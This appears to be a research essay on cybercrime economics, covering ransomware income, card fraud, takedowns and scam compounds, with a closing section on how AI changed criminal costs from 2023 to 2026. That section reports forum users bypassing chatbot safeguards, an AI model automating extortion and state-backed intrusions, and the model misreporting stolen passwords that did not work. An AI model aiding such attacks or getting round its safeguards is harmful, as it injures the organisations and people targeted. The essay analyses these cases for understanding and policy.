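In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams argued that mass attackers should prefer to reuse an old exploit because developing a new one has a high fixed cost. They predicted that these attackers would mostly exploit one flaw per version of a program, choose flaws that are easy to use, and adopt new ones slowly. Records of two million attacks supported these predictions. An organisation that repairs the few flaws in common use may therefore avoid most mass attacks, even if it leaves many other flaws unrepaired.

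These arguments apply to criminals who want money from ordinary users. They are less reassuring for a hospital or a bank, whose value is visible to everyone, and not at all reassuring for the target of a foreign intelligence service, which does not need to make a profit. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* states that attackers who select their victims do best when wealth is easy to see and concentrated in a few hands.

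### How a cybercrime grows and stops growing

Not every promising crime becomes a large one. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, compared cybercriminals to the founders of technology companies, who also have to get started, find customers and expand. Their account has six stages, as Hughes and colleagues summarise it. The theft of bank passwords can illustrate them:

| Stage | What it means | Example from password theft |
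|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Something makes the crime possible | Customers start banking online |
| Barriers to entry | Offenders need skills or resources | Somebody has to build a convincing fake bank website |
| Pathways to scale | Offenders find a way to grow | They send links to millions of people by email |
| Bottlenecks | Some step limits growth | There are too few money mules |
| Weak defenders | Nobody stops the crime, or attempts to stop it fail | Fake websites reappear as fast as firms remove them |
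| Saturation | Growth reaches a limit | Gangs compete for the same victims and mules |

Many criminal ventures stay small because, unlike start-ups, they have no outside investors and must pay for expansion out of profits, and no court will protect them from a competitor who steals from them. Hughes and colleagues add that the criminal underground rarely invents new kinds of exploit. It adapts what universities, security companies and governments have developed, much as burglars took up the oxyacetylene torch once engineering shops had made it common.

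Ransomware grew because it avoided the bottleneck of turning stolen data into money. A gang that locks a company's files does not need to find a buyer for them or recruit a mule to empty an account, because the victim pays the gang directly in cryptocurrency, which no bank can reverse. Herley had mentioned ransomware only briefly, as a possible way to make money from people who kept poor backups, and thought bank passwords were the most valuable thing a thief could steal from consumers. Colonial Pipeline paid about $4.4 million in 2021, more than the $2.7 million earned in all of 2010 by the owners of the botnet that sent a third of that year's spam.

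### What cybercrime costs

For a long time the most widely quoted figures on cybercrime came from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In 2011 Detica, part of the defence company BAE, estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, or about 1.8% of its national income. It attributed £21 billion of this to stolen business secrets and spying on companies, which few experts believed. The chief scientist at the Ministry of Defence then asked a group of academics what was really known about the costs, and they wrote *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* in response.

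Anderson and colleagues separated what criminals receive from three kinds of cost to everyone else. Direct losses fall on victims and include the time they spend sorting out their accounts. Indirect losses fall on society, for example when people avoid online banking for fear of fraud. Defence costs include antivirus software, fraud detection and policing. For each crime, Anderson's team looked for the best available figure, British or global, and usually estimated the other by assuming Britain accounts for 5% of the world economy.

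Some of the figures are much more reliable than others. Researchers had seen the internal records of three gangs that sold fake antivirus software, and those records showed a joint income of $97 million a year. The estimate of about $700 million in losses from people avoiding online banking came from multiplying the number of Britons who said security worries kept them away (16%) by a saving of $70 per customer. Anderson and colleagues called that estimate highly uncertain, and they refused to add up their table in case people quoted the total without the warnings.

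The broad pattern is clearer than any single number:

| Type of crime | Cost of the crime per citizen per year | Cost of defence and other indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| Older frauds now done online, such as tax and welfare fraud | A few hundred dollars | Defence and enforcement cost much less than the amount stolen |
| Payment card fraud | A few dollars to a few tens of dollars | Defence costs about as much as the losses; lost business costs several times more |
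| New crimes, such as fake antivirus | A couple of dollars in total | At least ten times what criminals earn |

The range for card fraud depends on which losses it includes. The British card losses in the study come to about $460 million, or roughly $7 per person. The larger figure makes sense only if it includes the business that shops and banks lose through fear of fraud.

Burglary and car theft cost victims more than is spent on criminal justice and defence, while the new crimes show the opposite pattern. Canada estimated that crime cost victims $47 billion in 2003, compared with $13 billion for criminal justice and $10 billion for defence. Anderson and colleagues thought the new crimes were more like robbery. In British figures from 2005, the average robber took £109, but the victim's distress, medical care and lost work cost more than £4,500. However, robbers get longer sentences than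 burglars, while cybercriminals get shorter ones.

From this they concluded that countries should perhaps spend less on antivirus software and firewalls, and certainly much more on catching offenders. The world was spending about $3.4 billion a year on antivirus products and about $400 million on policing cybercrime. A few gangs were behind many of the incidents, so arrests could have a large effect.

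The case for more policing is stronger than the case for less protection. Criminals may earn only a tenth of what is spent on defence because the defence works, in which case cutting it would let their earnings rise. Showing that the money is wasted would require knowing how much crime there would be without it, which the study could not measure. The study does show that the market for security can be large even when criminals take quite little, so spending on protection is a poor guide to how much they steal.

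Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and got much the same result, although phones had largely replaced PCs and many services had moved to the cloud. New computer crimes still cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the botnets and other systems behind online crime cost tens of dollars. The researchers judged that the authorities were particularly bad at prosecuting the people who run that infrastructure. In a talk summarising the work, Clayton (2020) put the cost of defence higher, at about $100 per person. Both studies came before single ransom payments reached tens of millions of dollars, so their estimates for new crimes are probably too low for the years after 2019. Later figures have not settled how much cybercrime costs, and GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* (2026)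 compares 27 different estimates.

The 2019 study also found that about half of all property crime, by number and by value, now took place online. It concluded that crime had moved to the internet over the previous decade rather than fallen. This weakens the claim that better security reduced crime as a whole, though immobilisers did prevent car thefts. Most people who steal passwords are not former burglars, so much of the change came from new offenders taking up new opportunities.

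Payment fraud had more than doubled in value since 2012, but legitimate payments had grown faster, so fraud made up a slightly smaller share of spending. Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, reproduced a slide from Clayton that described this as winning. The description was fair if winning meant containing fraud, since banks and shops could bear the losses and people kept using their cards.

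## Cutting off the income of spammers, card thieves and ransomware gangs

Police can rarely arrest a cybercriminal whose own government does not pursue him, but his income usually has to pass through banks, card networks or cryptocurrency exchanges in other countries. Researchers who bought goods from spammers in 2010 found that the spammers' weak point was the banks that handled their payments.

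### The banks behind the spam

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam. They followed the links to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed more than 100 orders to find out who handled the money.

A single sale could involve half a dozen countries. One email advertising Viagra led to a Russian web address, served by machines in China and Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

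Spammers could replace most links in this chain cheaply. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses, but a new address cost under a dollar and spammers could easily switch to another company. A bank account that could accept card payments was harder to replace, because it took days or weeks to arrange and few banks would knowingly take such customers. Just three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the goods.

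Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) called this research valuable but doubted that closing the three banks would end spam. Spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and much spam did not sell goods directly. Many of the sellers had changed banks within four months of the study.

Visa and Mastercard can fine banks for breaking their rules. In 2012, some of the same researchers reported that after brand owners made test purchases and complained to the two card networks, banks closed many of the sellers' accounts and several counterfeit-software businesses shut down. The complaints reduced the sellers' income without an arrest or a better spam filter. They worked because nearly all Western customers paid through these two networks, which could discipline a bank in any country.

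### Chip cards and online fraud

The card networks also helped to make stolen card details less useful. A magnetic stripe gives every shop the same data, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a new code for each purchase, which makes the card much harder to copy. Britain introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006, and its banking industry recorded these losses:

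| British card fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £130m | £170m | £36m |
| Purchases online, by phone or by post | £151m | £328m | £221m |
| All card fraud | £505m | £610m | £341m |

Counterfeiting rose at first because thieves could still copy the stripe and use the duplicate in countries without chip readers. It fell by 72% between 2004 and 2011 as more countries adopted chips and banks got better at spotting unusual foreign purchases. Meanwhile thieves turned to purchases where nobody checks the chip, and losses on these more than doubled in four years. The displacement was only partial, since total losses in 2011 were about a third below their 2004 level.

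The United States adopted chip cards later. From October 2015, shops without chip readers generally had to bear the cost of counterfeit fraud, which gave them a reason to buy the readers. According to the Federal Reserve, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, so the total increased. Remote fraud would probably have risen somewhat even without the chip, because online shopping was growing quickly.

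### Ransomware has more victims but fewer payers

Ransomware gangs avoid the card networks by demanding cryptocurrency. Their income is the number of attacks multiplied by the share of victims who pay and the average payment. Different companies, most of which sell security products or services, estimate these numbers from different evidence.

The usual source for total ransomware payments is Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency through public transaction records. Derrick reported in *Ransomware cashouts down 35% as victims snub demand* that payments fell by 35% in 2024, from a record $1.25 billion to $813 million. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, Chainalysis (2026) raised the 2024 figure to $892 million and put 2025 at $820 million, an apparent fall of 8%. But the company expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed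 $900 million as it identifies more payments. Its first estimates for the two years were $813 million and $820 million, so income probably stayed about level.

Most counts of ransomware attacks come from leak sites, where gangs name their victims and threaten to publish stolen data. The security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 names in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), up from 1,592 a year earlier (Check Point Research, 2025, *The State of Ransomware*). Comparitech, a technology research site, also found a record, with 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Growth was much slower in the first half of the year, when the security firm Bitdefender counted 4,641 claims, only 6% more than in the same months of 2025 (inside-it.ch, 2026, *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr*).

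Coveware is a company that helps victims respond to extortion. The share of its clients who paid fell from 28% in early 2024 to a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). It then rose slightly, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

| Measure | Who produces it | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
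|---|---|---|---|
| Total payments | Chainalysis | $892m in 2024 | $820m in 2025, likely to rise |
| Victims named on leak sites | Check Point | 1,592 in Q3 2025 | 2,830 in Q3 2026 |
| Share of victims who pay | Coveware | 19% in Q2 2026 | Just over 20% in Q3 2026 |
| Median payment | Coveware | $150,000 in Q2 2026 | $400,000 in Q3 2026 |
| Average payment | Coveware | $1.88m in Q2 2026 | $1.03m in Q3 2026 |

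Ransomware attacks can increase without bringing in more money if fewer victims pay. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* points out that leak sites can also make attacks appear to rise when they have not, because gangs mainly list victims who refuse to pay. Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 companies and lists every one that refuses. If the share that pays falls from 50% to 20%, the list grows from 500 names to 800 with no increase in attacks.

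The fall in the share of victims who pay can explain little of the latest increase. Among Coveware's clients, that share was 23% in the third quarter of 2025 and just over 20% a year later. This drop would lengthen the lists by 3% or 4%, but Check Point's count rose by 78%. Some of the names are unreliable, however, because gangs repost old victims or copy them from rivals. One group, DeadLock, apparently published a batch of older cases in July 2026.

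The median and the average can also move in opposite directions, as they did in both of the latest quarters. The Silent Ransom group stole confidential files from prominent law firms and extracted a few very large payments in the second quarter, which raised the average while the median halved. Only about a fifth of Coveware's clients pay, so a few cases can change either figure. Chainalysis found a much lower median than Coveware, $59,556 for 2025, up from $12,738 in 2024. Its data probably include many small victims who never hire a negotiator.

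Estimates of the share of victims who pay differ even more. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* gives Chainalysis' figures as 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, but Coveware's quarterly rates averaged about 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. Coveware's gradual decline is more plausible than a fall of more than half in one year. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 victims and found that, among those whose data attackers had encrypted, 48% paid. These victims are more likely to pay than those whose systems still work.

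Other case records are smaller. The security firm GuidePoint said that just under 21% of its clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, down from 50% a year earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). But it handled only 29 cases, so about six clients paid.

By Chainalysis' first estimates, gangs' average income per claimed victim fell by about a third in 2025, because claims rose by 50% while total payments barely changed. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* estimated in 2021 that attacks would become unprofitable only if fewer than 5% of victims paid. If that estimate is roughly right, the fall in income is substantial but still far from enough to make attacks unprofitable.

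### Why victims stopped paying

Many organisations now keep backups of their files. Gangs responded by stealing data as well as encrypting it, or by stealing it without encrypting it. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* reports that attackers used encryption in 78% of the extortion cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks handled in 2025, down from around 90% or more in earlier years.

Stealing data is quicker than encrypting it, but gives victims less reason to pay. A victim can test a decryption key, but cannot check whether a thief has deleted every copy of a file. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients whose data had been stolen but not encrypted paid a ransom.

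The gang Cl0p shows how the returns have changed. In 2021 it stole data from more than 100 organisations using an exploit for the file-transfer software Accellion. The exploit was reportedly worth a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of the organisations paid and that Cl0p earned tens of millions of dollars. By Cl0p's fifth such campaign, in late 2025, Coveware thought the method was becoming less effective.

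Victims have good reason to doubt criminals' promises to delete stolen data. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a business software company. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a second criminal group had samples of the data and the victims' names, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

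### What happened after the LockBit takedown

The best-known broken promise to delete stolen data was LockBit's. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other forces took over the servers of the gang, which accounted for 20% to 30% of all the victims that ransomware groups were naming at the time. According to Veeam, the police found that LockBit had not deliberately deleted any stolen data since 2022, even when victims had paid for deletion.

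The police used LockBit's own leak site to publicise what they had found. Trend Micro's *Operation Cronos Aftermath* explains that two leading criminal forums had recently banned LockBit's administrator, which made it harder for him to reassure his affiliates. LockBit had a new site running within days, but by mid-2025 it was naming only one or two victims a month, according to Flare's *The Fall of LockBit and the Rise of 2025 Ransomware Chaos*.

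LockBit relaunched in September 2025, asking new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. It was among the ten most active groups in early 2026, but it named fewer victims each quarter and had dropped out of the top ten by the third quarter. More than two and a half years after the takedown, it had not recovered its old position.

The affiliates recovered much sooner. Many joined RansomHub, which became the largest group before closing in April 2025. Qilin then recruited some of them, and its monthly victims rose from 36 to about 75. Across all groups, Check Point Research counted about 420 victims a month in mid-2024, 535 a year later and 943 in the third quarter of 2026. It says police action had limited effect because it mostly targeted administrators and servers, so the affiliates who break into companies stayed free.

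Ransomware payments were 2.3% higher in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, so all of that year's decline came in the second half, after the LockBit takedown. Another large group, BlackCat, had disappeared in March. It had received $22 million from the American company Change Healthcare, then kept the share it owed to the affiliate who had carried out the attack and still had the stolen data.

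These events may have reduced ransoms by damaging victims' trust in the gangs. Large groups have a commercial reason to supply working decryption keys, because future victims will hear if they do not. Small groups that last only a few months have less to lose, so paying them is riskier. A takedown can therefore reduce what attacks earn even if few people go to prison. Better backups were spreading at the same time, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

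The market has since split into smaller groups. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 groups named at least one victim, 42 of them for the first time, and the ten largest accounted for just 49% of the victims. Police can reach some of these groups. Spanish and German authorities dismantled a group called KillSec and arrested three people, including a 16-year-old suspected of being an operator. Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old with suspected links to the group ShinyHunters, and another alleged member was reportedly in custody in Jordan.

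Police have also targeted suppliers that many gangs share. In May 2025, Europol and several countries expanded Operation Endgame, which seized servers used to spread malicious software. This approach resembles the campaign against the spammers' banks, but a criminal can replace a server more easily than a bank account. Chainalysis says such operations have raised gangs' costs, but doesn't credit them with drastically reducing attacks.

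### Safe havens

American prosecutors named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as LockBit's administrator in May 2024, but nobody has arrested him. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and many ransomware programs will not run on computers set up for Russian users, which gives the local police little reason to act. Russia does sometimes arrest cybercriminals, including alleged members of the ransomware group REvil in 2022. Recorded Future (2025) calls the state's relationship with these criminals a "Dark Covenant".

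A safe haven protects an offender only while he stays there. American agents took Roman Seleznev, a Russian who sold stolen card numbers, into custody in 2014 while he was on holiday in the Maldives. A court sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but he returned to Russia in a 2024 prisoner exchange with the West. His case shows that Russian offenders can be punished, but also that a government can shorten even a severe sentence.

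Criminal punishment has almost no force against a state that steals. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions when it took about 59% of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025, according to *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025).

Governments can still try to make stolen money harder to spend. Some companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze the tokens. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that ransomware still relies mainly on bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. The FBI did recover 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins that Colonial Pipeline paid in ransom in 2021, because it had obtained the key to the account that held them.

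Laundering remains a large business. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of criminal cryptocurrency in 2025, out of a total of more than $82 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026).

### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

Much of the money these launderers handle comes from fraud. In guarded compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, workers befriend strangers online and persuade them to put money into fake investments. Many of the workers are victims too, lured by false job advertisements. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. The American government estimated that Americans lost more than $10 billion in 2024 to scams based in the region, about 12 times the ransomware payments that Chainalysis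 traced worldwide in 2025.

Scam compounds need buildings, electricity and local protection, so governments that want to close them know where they are. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet connections to parts of Myanmar where compounds operated, and local militias soon released about 7,000 people from them. Some compounds kept operating with generators and satellite internet. Earlier crackdowns had pushed scam operations from one part of the region to another.

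Prosecutors have also tried to confiscate the profits. In October 2025 the United States charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian company Prince Group, with running forced-labour scam compounds, and sought 127,271 bitcoins then worth about $15 billion. The company denied wrongdoing. Chen had been a prominent businessman with official connections in Cambodia for years before the country arrested him and sent him to China in January 2026. A host government may have reasons not to act, as did the American and Italian governments that tolerated the mafia.

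### Making banks refund their customers

Fraud victims often send the money themselves, so rules against unauthorised transfers do not protect them. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half.

A refund moves the loss to companies that can help prevent fraud, though it does not directly take anything from the thief. The receiving bank now has a reason to look for money mules among its own customers, whereas most of the loss used to fall on other banks' customers. The American rule on chip readers worked in much the same way.

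Critics fear that customers will become careless or invent losses. The rules partly address this by letting banks deduct up to £100 and refuse to reimburse grossly negligent customers, unless the customer was vulnerable. Banks can also become careless. The security engineer Ross Anderson argued that British banks had more trouble with cash-machine fraud than American ones because they could more easily blame the customer.

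The first results were mixed. Losses to this kind of fraud fell by 2% in 2024, to £451 million, but in the first half of 2025 they were 12% higher than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. Many banks had already been giving refunds under a voluntary code, so the effect of the new rules is hard to measure. The rules don't cover transfers abroad or cryptocurrency payments, so fraudsters can steer victims towards those.

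Banks complain that they pay for scams that begin on social media. European Union negotiators agreed in November 2025 that online platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after a warning should repay banks in some cases. Such a rule would shift some of the cost to companies that can block the fraud before the victim reaches the bank.

### Should governments ban ransom payments?

Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that each payment funds attacks on other people. A company deciding whether to pay has little reason to consider those people's losses. If every victim refused, the crime would bring in almost nothing. Palermo's shopkeepers faced the same problem with protection money, and the Addiopizzo movement tried to solve it by getting them to refuse together.

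Opponents of a ban on ransom payments argue that it punishes the victim. A hospital without its records may have to turn patients away, and a small firm without backups may close. Governments could allow exceptions for emergencies, but attackers would then know which victims are still allowed to pay. A ban would be fairer and more credible if governments also helped victims restore their systems, though it would be more expensive.

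The other main objection is that victims would pay secretly and stop reporting attacks to the police. Large companies have auditors and directors who could face prosecution, so they would probably obey. Small private firms could hide a payment more easily, and even a little evasion could keep attacks profitable.

Evidence from partial bans on ransom payments gives limited support to a wider ban. North Carolina prohibited public bodies from paying in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022. RansomHub still attacked Florida's health department in 2024, and published the stolen data when it wasn't paid. Attackers who choose victims by their weak security may not know or care about a local law. In Italy, kidnapping for ransom became rare after the state began freezing the assets of victims' families in 1991, but it had already fallen a long way from its peak in the 1970s.

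In July 2025 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and make other victims report their intention to pay. Starting with public bodies makes sense if they are the most likely to pay. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 72% of local and state government victims paid, the highest share of any sector. But gangs could turn to private companies, as robbers in Italy moved to banks without guards.

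The case for a general ban on ransom payments has weakened in one respect, because about four in five of Coveware's clients already refuse to pay. Those who still pay may be the victims with the fewest alternatives, so a ban would hurt them most. Compulsory reporting would burden victims much less, and would give governments payment figures that do not depend on the clients of a few security companies.

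## What AI has made cheaper for criminals, 2023 to 2026

Banks, police and victims have limited what many cybercriminals earn. AI mainly affects the other side of the attack condition, where it can lower c, the cost of an attempt. Criminals began trying language models, AI systems that write text and computer code, soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Cheaper attempts lead to much more crime only if AI cuts the cost of a step that was holding criminals back. The evidence up to late 2026 differs greatly from one step to the next:

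| Step | Main cost before AI | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing victims | Researching each person or company by hand | Much cheaper |
| Writing to them | Time, writing skill and fluency in the victim's language | Much cheaper |
| Writing code | Low already, since criminals copy or rent tools | Some time saved, mostly for people who can program |
| Getting in | Skilled work on each victim | Much cheaper in a few known cases, but nobody knows how many others there are |
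| Negotiating | Reading stolen files, setting a demand, writing to the victim | Cheaper in at least one known case |
| Cash-out | Mules, launderers and money lost to seizures | Little sign of change |

### Choosing victims and writing to them

Attackers send most phishing emails in identical copies to huge numbers of people, and nearly all fail. In spear phishing, the attacker researches one person and writes to them individually, which works much better but used to take a lot of labour. Language models can do both the research and the writing.

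In 2023, people could still write much more effective phishing emails than AI could. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an experiment in which 30% to 44% of recipients clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules about what makes a message convincing. Ordinary phishing emails got 19% to 28%.

The gap had closed a year later. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card. Participants named their university and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers recorded who clicked and told participants only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing.

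The researchers assigned the participants at random to four groups of about 25. One group received an ordinary phishing email and another received one written by human experts. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it, without human help. The fourth group received emails from the same tool that a person had checked and sometimes edited. The tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the people it researched.

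| Type of email | Share who clicked | Human time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | 15 minutes | −$4 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$2 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $95 |
| AI with human checks | 56% | 4 minutes | $37 |

The researchers took 34 minutes per person to do the same research and writing by hand, whereas the AI tool did it for about four cents. The groups were small, with three clicks in the ordinary phishing group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. That is enough to show that the tailored emails beat ordinary phishing, but too few to reveal a modest difference between AI and the experts. The experts also did worse than the human writers in 2023, so some of AI's apparent progress may come from differences between the two experiments.

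The profit estimates are much less certain than the click rates. They assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, averaging $136, and they subtract the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour as what the attacker could earn elsewhere. The 2.35% comes from legitimate online marketing, because no good figure exists for crime. With the lowest and highest rates among marketing industries, the profit from AI phishing could be from $18 to $339 an hour. The model also counts 15 minutes of work for every ordinary phishing email, although real mass phishers send one text to thousands of people.

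Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. At one email a minute, an attacker would get about 32 clicks an hour, and if each took only ten minutes to follow up, the profit would fall from $95 an hour to about $10. Florêncio and Herley had found a similar bottleneck in bank fraud, where criminals stole passwords far faster than they could use them.

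An attacker also has to build the tool, which the researchers estimated would take 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. The attacker would recover that cost after writing to between 2,900 and 54,000 people. This favours a business over a casual offender, though coding assistants have probably made such tools cheaper to build since 2024.

The same kind of model can recognise phishing. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the true rate of false alarms could easily be several per cent, which would be a nuisance in a busy inbox.

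### What AI did for users of criminal forums

People who discuss cybercrime online would probably have noticed if AI had made it much easier. Hughes and colleagues searched for words related to AI in a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from criminal forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and analysed about 3,200 in detail, and one member of the team read more than 20,000 others.

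AI had done little to help beginners commit technical crimes, partly because a lack of programming skill seldom stopped them. They could already copy working tools or rent them through cybercrime-as-a-service. Forum users who could program said AI saved them time on routine work, while those who could not often did not know why the code failed. The researchers found no credible account of a forum user using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

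Chatbots sold specifically for crime, such as WormGPT, received a lot of press coverage but seem to have been of little use. Most discussion of them consisted of requests for free access and speculation about the future. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results elsewhere.

Interest in these products declined after early 2024, and forum users focused on bypassing the safeguards of mainstream chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards deter large-scale use by adding cost and inconvenience, even though determined people can get past them. Criminals can also download open models, whose safeguards developers can't update once the models are downloaded. Forum users found these models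 slower and less capable, but this matters less as open models improve.

AI helped more with schemes that were already automated and earned very little from each victim. Forum users used it to run networks of fake social media accounts, fill websites with text that would attract search traffic and advertising money, and keep up romance scams with more people at once. Platforms detect automation partly by its repetitiveness, and AI can vary messages as a person would. These schemes still took a lot of human work, and some earned only a few hundred dollars a week.

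Many people had the same idea, so each could earn less. Search engines began to answer questions with AI summaries, so fewer people visited the junk websites. Romance scammers complained that potential victims had become more suspicious or were talking to chatbots instead. Some went back to giving fewer people more personal attention and charging more for it. AI had lowered the cost of these schemes (c in the attack condition), but the payoff (b) had also fallen.

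The researchers later added discussions up to July 2026. By then, forum users had widely adopted Claude, as legitimate programmers had, but they used it mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and many people announced a finished project but then found they could not make money from it. The researchers advised governments and companies not to panic.

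### The cases that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has reported much more capable offenders among its own users. In August 2025 it said that one person had used Claude's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. Claude helped break in, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

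This is the clearest evidence that AI can reduce the cost of breaking into systems and negotiating with victims. An extortionist would normally have needed partners or hired specialists for several of these steps. The same report described a person with little apparent technical skill who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI doesn't help beginners.

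In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported stealing passwords that did not work. Hughes and colleagues note that the group used AI mainly to coordinate ordinary, freely available tools, and they cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate. But as Schneier argued in 2000 about automated crime, failures matter less when each attempt costs little.

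Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, scams and fraud. Paganini's *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (2026) describes one of these cases, in which attackers searched that many apps for confidential data. Nobody could do this by hand, but AI can make it practical to search for victims even when hardly any of the candidates are worth attacking. Apart from one case in which somebody was illicitly copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most powerful models.

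In February 2026, Amazon's security staff described a similar offender, a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills who had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attacker relied on weak passwords and moved on when a network was well protected.

These cases show what some criminals can do with AI, but they are a poor guide to how many do it. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. The forum study shows how misleading such a selection can be. When researchers used an AI model to pick out discussions of AI-assisted programming, the results gave a wholly different impression from their random samples, in which such discussions were rare. AI companies also see what people ask their models to do, but seldom learn whether a victim paid.

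### Do open forums miss the most capable criminals?

The forum study covers sites that anyone can join, but skilled gangs mostly talk in private. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limit. For example, they found little first-hand discussion of using cloned voices or faked video to defraud companies, and suspected that more professional groups were keeping such work to themselves.

The researchers argue, however, that a really profitable method would not stay private for long, because somebody would start selling it. Criminals have sold one another almost everything else, from infected computers to customer support, but the researchers found no market for AI tools that run a cybercrime.

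This argument is weaker for AI than for earlier tools. Criminals sold botnets and ransomware to each other because no legitimate company offered them, but anyone can subscribe to a mainstream AI model. When forum users asked for software that could browse websites like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own products. The person who extorted 17 organisations might also have had no reason to buy or sell anything on a forum.

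The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible. AI has most helped people who already had skills or a working business, and it seems to have done much less for the average forum member. Skilled groups are few, but each can cause far more damage than a typical forum member, so the modest changes on the forums are weak evidence about total losses.

### What did AI contribute to the Binance theft?

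On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they moved the money in around 20 minutes. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it.

Some people immediately saw the theft as a sign of what AI would bring. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the commentator Eric Schiffer's prediction the day after the theft, four days before Binance published its own findings.

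*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's findings that the attackers worked patiently for five months, using mostly familiar methods. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of interviews with a fake company. He then downloaded a coding test containing malware.

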